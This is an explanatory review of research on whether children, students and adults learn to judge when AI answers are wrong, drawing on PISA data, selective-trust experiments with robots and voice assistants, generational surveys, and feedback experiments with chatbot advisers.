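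In these figures, 83% of students report checking their sources. But when researchers watched students do it, almost none of the American high-school students in the Stanford group's study managed to trace the misleading video about voter fraud. Most teenagers probably know that they are supposed to check, and it is easy to say so in a questionnaire. The 46% is therefore better read as the share who endorse good habits than as the share who practise them. The second half of the question also doesn't directly measure trust in AI, since a student may respect scientific evidence and still accept a chatbot's false account of it.

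The reading test is more informative because it measures performance. Reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, the largest drop in any of the three main subjects. The decline was especially large in evaluating information, connecting several sources and thinking critically about a text. The share of students who answered quickly and wrongly, which the OECD calls "hasty reading", nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%.

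People need these skills to check what a chatbot tells them. Someone who reads hastily is likely to miss an error, even after seeing many chatbot answers.

AI cannot have started the decline in reading scores. They peaked around 2012, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, and ChatGPT came out a decade later. Andreas Schleicher, who heads PISA, rejects the pandemic as an explanation because the decline started much earlier, K-12 Dive reports. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, notes in the report's preface that the decline coincided with more screen time and less reading for pleasure, though that is another correlation.

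AI might still have made things worse since 2022. Between then and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged families and by 4 points among disadvantaged students. Advantaged students also use AI more often, so the difference would fit with AI weakening their reading. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and PISA does not follow the same students over time. The safer conclusion is that years of reading on screens did not improve these skills or keep them from declining.

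### What the 2027 results could add

PISA 2025 included a new test, Learning in the Digital World, of how students use digital tools, for example to build models, run experiments and write programs. So far the OECD has published only the part on computational problem solving, which involves breaking a complex problem into steps that can be solved with such tools. Almost two-thirds of students in OECD countries reached the level the OECD considers solid. The OECD reports that only half of students both reached that level and had basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. Roughly one student in seven therefore handles the tools well but lacks basic proficiency in at least one of those subjects. Such a student could look capable with AI and still have trouble telling when it is wrong.

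The OECD will publish the full results and analysis in May 2027. They could show whether students who use AI often are better or worse at solving problems with digital tools, which is closer to the skill in question than a science score is. If the analysis also covers how students worked, it might show which students notice and fix mistakes, a habit that matters a great deal in checking AI output.

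Two gaps will probably remain. ICILS and PISA test only teenagers, so they cannot show whether adults would do better. Neither study has given students a mix of right and wrong AI answers and recorded which ones they accepted. The new test will not measure over-reliance either, unless it includes advice that is sometimes wrong.

The next round of ICILS, in 2028, will at least test a more relevant group, students who were about eight years old when ChatGPT appeared. Researchers will be able to compare them with eighth-graders who took the test before chatbots were common.

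## How young children judge robots and voice assistants

Psychologists have recorded which of a machine's answers young children accept, which the international tests did not do for older students. Their usual method, the selective-trust experiment, comes from research on how children choose whom to learn from. The machines have mostly been small robots and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which are simpler than today's chatbots.

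### How the experiment works

In a selective-trust experiment, an informant first names objects that the child already knows, either rightly or wrongly. The informant then names objects that the child has never seen, using made-up words such as "lorp". The child cannot know whether these names are right, so the best guide is the informant's earlier accuracy. Researchers record whether the child accepts the new names, and compare children who saw an accurate informant with children who saw an inaccurate one.

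In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child met one informant, either a woman or a humanoid robot called NAO. The woman copied the robot's movements to keep the two comparable, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, and a separate experimenter asked the questions so that children would not feel pressure to agree with the informant. Children accepted new names from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate woman. When the informant had been inaccurate, children older than about four and a half distrusted the robot and the woman alike, whereas younger children trusted the robot less than the woman.

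In a Chinese experiment, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025, *Living in a digital ecology*) assigned 180 preschoolers, averaging just over four years old, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children's trust in the voice assistants and robots depended on how accurate the machines had been, but children tended to trust humans even after the humans made errors.

These two experiments are the best evidence for the view that growing up with AI produces better calibrated trust. The children became less willing to learn from a machine that had made mistakes, though nobody had taught them to be wary of machines in general. At around age four, they were stricter with machines than with people.

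But that strictness may fade as children have more contact with robots. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, when few preschoolers would have encountered a humanoid robot. They suggest, according to Asia Research News, that children who have had little contact with robots may trust them less than people, and that more contact with smart machines could lead children to see them as intelligent and reliable.

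### Do children favour machines or people?

Results conflict when neither the machine nor the person has made a mistake. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 90 Chinese children aged four to six and 30 adults chose between a smart speaker and a woman when the two gave different names for unfamiliar objects or different advice about the customs of an invented people. Overall, both children and adults trusted the speaker more than the woman. Six-year-olds trusted it more than younger children did, and the adults, who were 22 on average, trusted it most.

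In an experiment described by MIT Technology Review, Chinese children aged five to eight overwhelmingly trusted their teacher over the internet, even when the teacher was wrong. For example, they heard that the internet gave 600 days for Mars to go round the sun and that their teacher said 700, when the true figure is 687. They also preferred other children to the internet. But *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 310 US children aged four to six who were asked science questions preferred a voice assistant to another child or a teacher.

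One likely reason is that the teacher was the more familiar source in one experiment and the assistant was in the other. The children in the Mars experiment were judging their own teacher against "the internet", which Judith Danovitch, one of the researchers, thinks young children find hard to grasp. Haber and colleagues showed each child a picture of an unnamed teacher and a picture of whichever assistant the child knew best. They acknowledge that this imbalance may have influenced the results.

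Children's trust also depends on the kind of question. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, ran two studies, each with 80 children aged four to five or seven to eight. The older children were more inclined than the younger ones to trust a voice assistant for facts, and more inclined to trust a human they knew was the experimenter's friend for personal information about the experimenter. This sensible division of trust is an example of what Lee and See call specificity.

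Children may also enjoy asking a machine without being more likely to believe it. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged five and six choose whom to ask where unusual animals live. The children mostly chose an Amazon Echo over a person in the room. When the two disagreed, the children were not clearly more likely to believe the Echo, even though it was always right. The person said, for example, that tarsiers, which are small primates, live in Alaska and Antarctica. Wojcik and colleagues note that the children may have felt obliged to side with the person.

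Some experiments make children choose between two informants, while others present only one. A child who slightly prefers robots can choose the robot over an equally good human informant, even if they would have accepted either one's answer alone. This might explain why Li and Yow found no preference after accurate answers, while Stower, Kappas and Sommer found that 111 children aged three to six tended to prefer a robot when it and a human had both been accurate. When only one had been accurate, the children tended to follow that one.

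The findings are more consistent on how children respond to errors. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, with 90 children aged three to five and 30 adults, every age group preferred the informant that had named familiar objects correctly. Accuracy affected the children's final answers about as much as the adults'. But the experimenter had told the children beforehand which informant would be right, so some of them may have been following an adult's advice. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found that three-year-olds noticed accuracy but hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds followed accurate robots.

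### Mistakes that children cannot see

In the first stage of a selective-trust experiment, children can spot mistakes immediately because the mistakes are about things they already know, such as what a ball is. But people usually ask an assistant about things they don't know. A six-year-old who asks Alexa how fish breathe may not be able to recognise a wrong answer, and so may have no reason to trust the next one less.

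*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this situation. In an online game, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults guessed the names of eight unfamiliar objects, choosing from three made-up words each time. A partner on video, either the robot NAO or a woman, suggested a name first. The partner was right about the first four objects and wrong about the last four. Players could not judge the suggestions from the words alone, but after each choice they learned whether the partner had been right.

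| Share who chose the partner's suggestion | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First object, before any feedback | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| After one mistake | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two mistakes | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three mistakes | 11–25% | 32–46% |

The ranges cover versions of the game in which the partner was a robot or a woman and responded to each mistake by admitting it, apologising for it or boasting about it. A player choosing at random would pick the partner's suggestion a third of the time.

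Flanagan and colleagues compared how often players followed their partner before and after learning of the first mistake. The rate fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds but by only 33 among adults. Four- and five-year-olds did not clearly differ from either group. Just over half the adults still followed the woman after she had twice boasted of giving them the wrong name.

The adults may have paid less attention, because they played unsupervised while an experimenter guided the children over a video call. They may also have had a good reason to be slow. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults know from experience that people are rarely always right or always wrong. If the partner had started giving right answers again, the children who had stopped listening would have relied on it too little.

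The experiment shows that children can learn to distrust a machine on a subject they know nothing about if someone tells them when it is wrong. Children who use an assistant at home seldom get this feedback, and the same is true of adults who use AI repeatedly.

Chatbots also mix occasional wrong answers with many right ones, whereas the informants in these experiments were consistently right or wrong for long stretches. Learning that a particular robot is unreliable helps a child avoid that robot, but it does not help much in spotting the wrong answers from an assistant that is usually right.

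Haber and colleagues came closer to testing that skill by varying the quality of the explanations. For half of the children, the assistant gave real explanations, such as that fish take oxygen from water through their gills, while the teacher or other child gave circular ones, such as that fish breathe under the water and do not live on land. For the other half, they swapped the two. Even a child who knew no biology could notice that a circular explanation explains nothing.

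Most children preferred the assistant anyway. They tended to rate it "very good" at explaining even when all its explanations were circular, but were evenly split over a teacher who gave the same explanations. Each child had to choose between the two, and when the teacher's explanations were better, more chose the teacher and fewer chose the assistant. Quality did not outweigh most children's preference for the assistant, but Haber and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. The children also said whose answer they liked, which is not quite the same as believing it.

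Children sometimes follow robots even when the robots are obviously wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* describes an experiment in which children had to pick out two lines of the same length. They were right 87% of the time when alone and 75% of the time when robots took part and gave wrong answers. Because the children could see the lines for themselves, the drop looks like commission errors, though a group of robots may exert more pressure than a single smart speaker.

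### Does an assistant at home improve judgement?

If growing up with assistants taught children when to believe them, children with more experience should do better in such experiments. Researchers have rarely checked whether they do. Li and colleagues did not ask whether families owned a voice assistant, and list this as a limitation. Haber and colleagues did ask parents about assistants at home, but kept the answers for a larger project.

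Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found that having a voice assistant at home was unrelated to whether children chose to ask an assistant or a person. Wojcik and colleagues found no link between children's choices and the time they had spent on interactive devices the day before, but they had that information for only 25 children, and the most common answer was zero minutes. Both studies looked at which source children preferred, so neither shows whether experience helps children tell good answers from bad ones.

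The most relevant evidence comes from *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, 2025), which showed 124 US children aged five to 12, and 115 of their parents, pairs of smart speakers answering the same question. One speaker in each pair gave an exact answer, and the other said that it did not know because nobody could answer the question precisely. Some questions could be answered exactly, such as how many keys a piano has, but others could not, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world, for which one speaker gave a figure of exactly 809,343,573,353,235. Participants chose the speaker they thought was better each time. Someone with good judgement would choose the exact answer about the piano and the admission of ignorance about the leaves, so the task measures something close to discrimination between reliable and unreliable answers.

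Older children did better. From about age eight, they usually preferred the admission of ignorance for unanswerable questions about the future, and from about ten they did so for impossible counts. On answerable questions, children chose the admission less than a quarter of the time, so the older ones were not simply warier of exact answers.

But children who used smart speakers were more likely than other children to prefer an exact answer when a question was unanswerable, particularly at older ages. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that these children may have used the speakers as calculators or homework aids and come to overestimate what they can do. If so, the children had learned from experience that speakers are good at answering questions, but not which questions they can't answer.

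This result alone cannot establish that smart speakers harm judgement, because parents reported only whether their child used one, not how often or for what, and families with speakers may differ from others in many ways. The published statistics also seem to contain a mistake, since the margins of error given for this result do not include the estimates. Still, the finding does not fit the idea that exposure makes children more discerning.

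The improvement with age probably has little to do with smart speakers. In experiments by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2016), children from about age nine preferred human experts who admitted ignorance over those who gave exact answers to unanswerable questions. Children made the same judgement about speakers at a similar age, which suggests that general mental development accounts for much of the change. A parent who sees a child become more sensible about Alexa between the ages of five and ten could easily overestimate how much using it helped.

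Living with an assistant does not necessarily teach children what it is. In a Scottish survey of 166 children aged six to 11, 93% had a smart speaker at home, according to Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings*. The University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities* reports that about three in ten of the children believed a smart speaker could think for itself, and another four in ten were unsure.

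### The few studies with chatbots

Experiments with chatbots would most directly test whether children who grow up with AI learn when to believe it, but few exist. Murugavel and Girouard questioned 125 children aged seven to 14 for *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*. They say it is unclear whether children prefer AI to people, though children often prefer search engines and smart speakers to people. Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025), in a paper also titled *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*, outlined an experiment in which 216 children of the same ages would judge answers to health questions from a chatbot or a human, but they had not yet begun collecting data.

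The existing research consists mostly of small classroom or design studies. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), students tended to trust ChatGPT's output, then became more sceptical after researchers showed them examples of its errors. Preschoolers respond similarly to robots. However, the researchers had picked out the errors for the students, and a general loss of trust can lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

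Without help, children may be persuaded by how an answer is presented. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites children who trusted ChatGPT's working for a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical, even though the answer was wrong. It also notes that children are more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar subjects, where they have the most reason to ask it.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which children built chatbots and researchers compared the children's trust in them with a score for how well the children had designed them. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the scores justified, while high-school students' trust followed the scores more closely. The two age groups had different lessons, settings and schedules, so age may not explain the difference. Some children also seemed to judge a chatbot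 by whether it served its purpose rather than whether its answers were correct.

These results don't show whether children who use chatbots more become better at judging them. The French middle-school study comes closer, and in it students who reported greater familiarity with ChatGPT were worse at evaluating its answers. No published experiment appears to have measured children's use of chatbots at home and then tested which right and wrong answers they accept.

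Researchers could lend a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of families and test all the children before and afterwards on a mixture of right and wrong answers. Such an experiment would be feasible, since Lovato (2019) placed a voice assistant in the homes of 40 families for two weeks to study how children aged five to eight questioned it. It would be harder to run with older children because so many of them already use chatbots.

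## How generations differ in trusting chatbots

Experiments on children seldom include people who first used AI late in life, so they cannot show whether starting early leads to better judgement. Comparing generations of adults is a more direct test, although even today's youngest adults were already teenagers when ChatGPT appeared. In one detailed comparison, Gen Z (born from 1997 to 2012) trusted a chatbot less than older people did, but this doesn't mean they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Surveys also find that many young people are uneasy about AI, although about half of young Americans use it every week.

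### Four generations rate the same answers

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed a simulated chatbot to 1,485 US adults, split about evenly among four generations. Participants clicked to send 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, such as whether someone already taking Tylenol should take Topamax. The researchers had also prepared the answers, so everyone received the same information. Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers, and the chatbot called itself "I" for some and "the system" for others.

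After each answer, participants rated how accurate and how risky it was, and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end they rated how trustworthy the system was overall and how human it seemed. This is how each generation's ratings compared with the average of all four:

| | Gen Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–42) | Gen X (43–57) | Baby Boomers (58–77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | Lower | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |
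| Accuracy of the answers | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Human-likeness | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |

The differences were moderate. Gen Z participants' odds of giving a higher rating were about a third below the average for trustworthiness and about a quarter below it for accuracy. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for education, gender, race and ethnicity.

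Baby Boomers also rated the answers as less accurate than average, so trust did not simply rise with age. Yet they found the chatbot more human-like, so people can see a machine as human-like without believing everything it tells them.

Hearing the voice slightly raised people's ratings of accuracy, even though the information was the same. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that this effect differed between generations. Gen Z was less trusting overall, but apparently no better at ignoring the voice, which had no bearing on whether the answers were right.

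Overall, no generation was more inclined than the others to check answers. Participants of all ages were more likely to say they would check an answer about medication than one about cooking, which makes sense because a mistake about medication could do more harm. This difference was larger among older people, who were more likely than younger people to say they would check answers about health and medication, and less likely to say so for cooking, travel and careers.

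Older people's intentions therefore followed the stakes more closely, but this may have little to do with how well they understand AI. Cohn and colleagues point out that older adults are more likely to have a health condition and to take several medicines, so a wrong answer would matter more to them. Many have also cooked for decades and may feel able to judge a recipe without looking it up. Participants only said what they would do, and nobody observed whether they did it.

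### A test without wrong answers

All 20 answers in the study were accurate, as far as the researchers could tell, so the lower ratings from Gen Z and Baby Boomers leaned, if anything, slightly towards under-reliance. Cohn and colleagues say that both generations were more sceptical than the quality of the answers warranted, and they list the absence of wrong answers as a limitation.

Suppose instead that ten of the answers had been wrong. One Gen Z participant might have marked down only those ten, while another might have marked down all 20 by half as much. Their average ratings would be the same, even though only the first had told wrong answers from right ones. The study therefore cannot show whether any generation's trust is better calibrated, although an abstract on Google's research site is titled *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language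 models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The abstract gives a slightly larger sample, of 1,530.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that younger adults may be warier because greater exposure to AI has made them more alert to its inaccuracies and biases. This is the most favourable view of growing up with AI, but the study offers little support for it. The researchers did not measure participants' experience with technology. Baby Boomers, who use chatbots much less, also doubted the answers' accuracy, so exposure cannot be the only source of doubt.

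The ratings also predate the article, since Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues reported them in *Believing Anthropomorphism* in May 2024, for a larger group of 2,165 people. Even the youngest participants were therefore at least 16 when ChatGPT appeared. They grew up with the internet and perhaps with voice assistants, but not with chatbots.

The study also does not establish that the differences come from generation rather than age. Cohn and colleagues tested whether four generational groups explained the ratings better than age in years did, and for accuracy the groups did much better. But the analysis treated the effect of age as a straight line, which cannot fit ratings that are highest in the middle of the age range, whereas four separate groups can. The groups would therefore also fit better if people of any generation became more trusting in their thirties and less trusting in their sixties.

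### Which age group responds better to errors?

Other research is mixed on whether younger people trust machines less. Cohn and colleagues cite studies in which younger people trusted voice assistants more than middle-aged people did, and others in which they trusted self-driving cars and virtual health workers less than older people did. In one comparison of students and their teachers, the teachers were more likely to say they would check generative AI's output.

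An earlier experiment on self-driving cars, also cited by Cohn and colleagues, is more relevant because it varied the machine's reliability. Adults aged 18 to 51 and adults aged 65 to 87 reported similar trust overall, but the younger group lowered its trust more when the car failed. This suggests that the younger group's trust was better calibrated, though participants were rating imagined situations and many in that group were middle-aged.

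*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports that participants aged 18 to 24 trusted right and wrong AI advice about equally, while older groups trusted wrong advice less. In a nine-country experiment in which people identified aircraft with an AI's help, age made almost no difference.

Older people may still be easier to persuade on some questions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 for their views on two moral dilemmas, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite view. About a third of participants changed sides on each dilemma, and the older group tended to do so more often. People who had been less sure of their first judgement were more likely to change sides, but neither trust in AI nor earlier experience with language models predicted who would.

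People who had used chatbots before were apparently no harder to sway, which is useful evidence about the effect of exposure. But the dilemmas, which involve sacrificing one person to save five, have no agreed answer, so someone who changed sides may have been too easily led or may have recognised a good argument.

### What surveys ask young people

Surveys reach far more people than most experiments, but their definitions of trust in AI vary. Gallup, a US polling company, asked Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel. According to Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 22% said it made them excited, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier. The share who said it made them angry rose nine points to 31%, and 42% said it made them anxious. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people from 24 February to 4 March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial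 intelligence* (2026).

Gallup also asked respondents with jobs which they would trust most: work done by a person without AI, by a person using AI, or by AI alone. Sixty-nine per cent chose work done without AI and 28% chose work done by a person using it. But this result concerns how people regard other people's work. Someone might prefer a colleague's unaided report because it shows more effort, and still believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

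*Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures that are even less direct evidence of trust in chatbots' answers. In September 2025, 61% of US adults under 30 said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% said the same about forming meaningful relationships. Both figures were roughly 20 points higher than among people aged 65 and over. In February 2026, 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 16% across all ages. People can hold these views and still think that chatbots usually get their facts right.

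A survey in England seems to contradict the American ones. In August 2026, the think tank Public First questioned more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 for *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever*, a report by the historian Anthony Seldon and the investor Tim Bunting. Of those surveyed, 47% trusted AI over a human to check a fact (BriefTea, *47% of England's youth trust AI more than humans for facts*), and the share was higher among young men (Black Country Radio, *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking*). 38% agreed that they were better at using AI than their teachers (Greensheets, *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns*, 2026).

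The preference behind the 47% figure could reflect good judgement rather than over-reliance. A chatbot may well be a better source than a randomly chosen person for the capital of Mongolia, for example. The interpretation depends largely on whether respondents had in mind a friend, a teacher or an expert, and press reports don't include the exact question. The survey also covered only young people, so it cannot show whether they trust AI more than their parents do.

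PhilSTAR Life's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) describes another poll of young people in England, conducted by YouGov for the youth charity OnSide. About 40% turned to AI for advice, support or company, but only 6% of those who talked to chatbots trusted them more than a real person. This does not conflict with the 47%, because someone can trust a machine more to check a fact and still trust a person more in general. The gap mostly reflects the different questions the polls asked.

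General worry about AI varies too. The polling company Survation interviewed 2,087 UK teenagers for the BBC and found that 66% were not worried about AI and 28% were (Forrest, 2026, *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*). A larger share of young Americans, 42%, felt anxious in Gallup's poll, but the two polls covered different ages and countries and asked different questions.

Younger adults can even appear more trusting when a survey asks about AI answers rather than AI in general. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them, and that younger adults were slightly more likely to trust them outright. Many respondents said they verified such answers, especially on health or politics. All of these surveys rely on self-reports, and none tested whether respondents could spot a wrong answer.

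### Why sceptics still rely on chatbots

In Gallup's poll, 51% of respondents used AI at least once a week, about the same as in 2025, but their feelings about it had become much more negative. PISA 2025 found that many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork. In Survation's interviews, 51% of teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023.

Part of the explanation is that the people who dislike AI most are often those who don't use it. In Gallup's survey, 59% of those who never used AI said it made them angry, compared with 18% of daily users, while 4% said they were excited about it, compared with 44% of daily users. Gallup concludes that people who are more familiar with AI tend to view it more favourably, but this may be because people who like AI use it more. Even among daily users, the share who said they were excited had fallen by 18 percentage points from a year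 earlier.

Many people, however, use generative AI and also worry about its accuracy. DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months and that 74% were concerned that its information might be inaccurate. If both figures refer to the same group of adults, at least 33% did both, since the two shares add up to 133%.

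That is reasonable, because a tool that is sometimes wrong can still save time. Suppose a student believes that a chatbot is wrong one time in ten and needs five minutes to check each answer. Checking everything would take 50 minutes for each mistake found. For a homework question worth one mark, the student may decide not to check, and then accept the wrong answer along with the nine right ones. The student could be right about how often the chatbot makes mistakes and still not know which answer to doubt.

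University students seem to behave similarly. The polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 students in Great Britain in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) reports that the vast majority had noticed problems in work produced by AI, but fewer than half said they regularly checked its output. As with PISA's questions about checking sources, the share who actually do so may be lower.

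Young people's scepticism about AI is poor evidence that they will oversee it well. A worker who believes AI is bad for society might examine its output more carefully, but might also approve it quickly to get through the day's cases.

### Experienced students who think less or know less than they suppose

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities to see whether those with more AI experience were better protected against its effects on their thinking. They should be if experience teaches people to use AI thoughtfully. The students reported how much they trusted generative AI and how much they used it for coursework. They also rated their habits of reflecting on their work, wanting to understand it and thinking critically.

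Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported weaker habits of all three kinds. The link was strongest for reflection, where a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.66 standard deviations below average. According to the researchers' statistical model, students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and, as a result, reported less engagement with their coursework.

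Choudhuri and colleagues then split the students into halves by how much earlier experience they had with generative AI. The links between trust, use and disengagement did not differ significantly between the two halves, or between students in the earlier and later years of their degrees. Earlier experience therefore gave no detectable protection, although with only about 150 students in each half, the survey could have missed a modest benefit.

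The study relies entirely on self-reports from a single point in time. Students who already disliked effortful thinking may have turned to AI for that reason, so the results do not show that AI weakened their habits. Some of the published margins of error do not contain their own estimates, so the exact sizes may be unreliable. Less reflection could plausibly lead to more over-reliance, but the survey cannot show that it did, because the researchers did not test whether students would accept wrong answers.

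Students may also mistake experience with AI for knowledge of it. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed questionnaires from 152 Shanghai pupils who had used chatbots and were about 16 on average. Pupils who rated their AI literacy higher did not trust chatbots significantly more or less. Trust also differed within this generation, with boys trusting chatbots more than girls did.

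The researchers then interviewed 15 pupils who had used chatbots extensively. Most said they understood AI fairly well, but when asked how it worked, they could describe only what it did, such as chatting or answering questions. Qiu and colleagues concluded that pupils tend to overestimate their AI literacy. That is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but the researchers did not test the pupils' knowledge. Pupils who can't explain how a chatbot works may also still be able to spot its mistakes.

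Fourteen of the 15 pupils described unsatisfactory answers, including invented references for an essay and distorted accounts of Chinese literature and history. Few stopped using chatbots as a result. Some sensibly asked fewer questions of the kind that had gone wrong, but many blamed the way they had asked and tried to improve their prompts. Those pupils may get better at using a chatbot without becoming more suspicious of its answers.

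## Whether repeated use teaches people when AI is wrong

The Shanghai pupils noticed some of their chatbots' mistakes, but they could not know how many they had missed. That may limit what anyone learns from using AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that gave people several conversations with the same assistant and told only some participants the correct answers. People relied less on a bad assistant when they learned that it had been wrong. Without that information, they followed it about as often as a good one.

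### Four experiments on feedback

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants did no better than guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to its answer in that last conversation. The instructions warned all participants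 that the adviser might be wrong.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while another 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. Both experiments ended with a question on which the student had felt especially unsure. Experiment 3, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It ended with the question that each student had most confidently answered correctly, so anyone who followed the assistant there gave up a right answer.

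| Share who took the adviser's answer in the last conversation | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

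Experiment 3 gives the cleanest comparison because it randomly assigned which students received feedback. With feedback, 67% of students followed the assistant that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students without feedback did detect some errors. In Experiment 2, they estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all three about equally. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted 81% of the assistant's true claims that contradicted them and only 48% of its false ones. But those who had resisted false claims were no warier of the assistant at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that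 the adviser is unreliable.

Even clear feedback had limited effect when people were unsure of themselves. Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its answer to the last question. Most participants had trusted the assistant from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they learned of its errors. The children who played the naming game with a robot also stopped following it once they learned it was wrong.

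### An assistant's record and its individual answers

In Experiment 3, the assistant gave only correct answers until its last one, which was wrong. Of the students who had received feedback on its answers, 67% followed the wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally good assistant without feedback. The students who received feedback had correctly learned that the assistant was usually right, and this seems to have left them more exposed to its first error.

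In Experiment 1, the assistant's last answer was right for some students and wrong for others, which allows a rough calculation of discrimination. Students accepted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, so discrimination was −6 percentage points, statistically no different from zero. Feedback had taught students which assistant to trust, but not how to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

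In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online and compared GPT-5, a newer AI model, with human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to argue for. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record also increased the AI's influence much more than it increased the human advisers' influence.

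In the last conversation, people accepted 78% of the AI's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, a gap of 15 points. With human advisers, they accepted 65% and 33%, a gap of 32 points. The difference between the gaps could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think people judge an AI's claims better than a person's. The human advisers were not experts, though. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer. A good teacher or doctor might have been far more convincing.

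The students in Experiment 1 averaged 21.6 years old and were probably about 19 when ChatGPT appeared. They are close to the generation that people expect to be good at telling when AI is wrong, but they did not learn to do this from experience alone. However, the researchers did not give an older group the same test. The adults in Experiment 4 averaged 36.8 years old, but they all received feedback and talked to a different model, so comparing them with the students would not isolate the effect of age. The experiments also did not compare heavy chatbot users with light users.

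### Confidence and knowledge of the subject

In all four experiments, people were harder to persuade when they had been more confident in their first answer, which mainly helped them keep right answers. In a statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted to the data from all four, an AI would talk people who had been 50% confident out of a right answer 82% of the time and out of a wrong answer 83% of the time, so they would be about as likely to accept a false claim as a true one. For people who had been 90% confident, the figures were 60% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones.

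However, confidence doesn't reliably protect people from AI errors. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the AI, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

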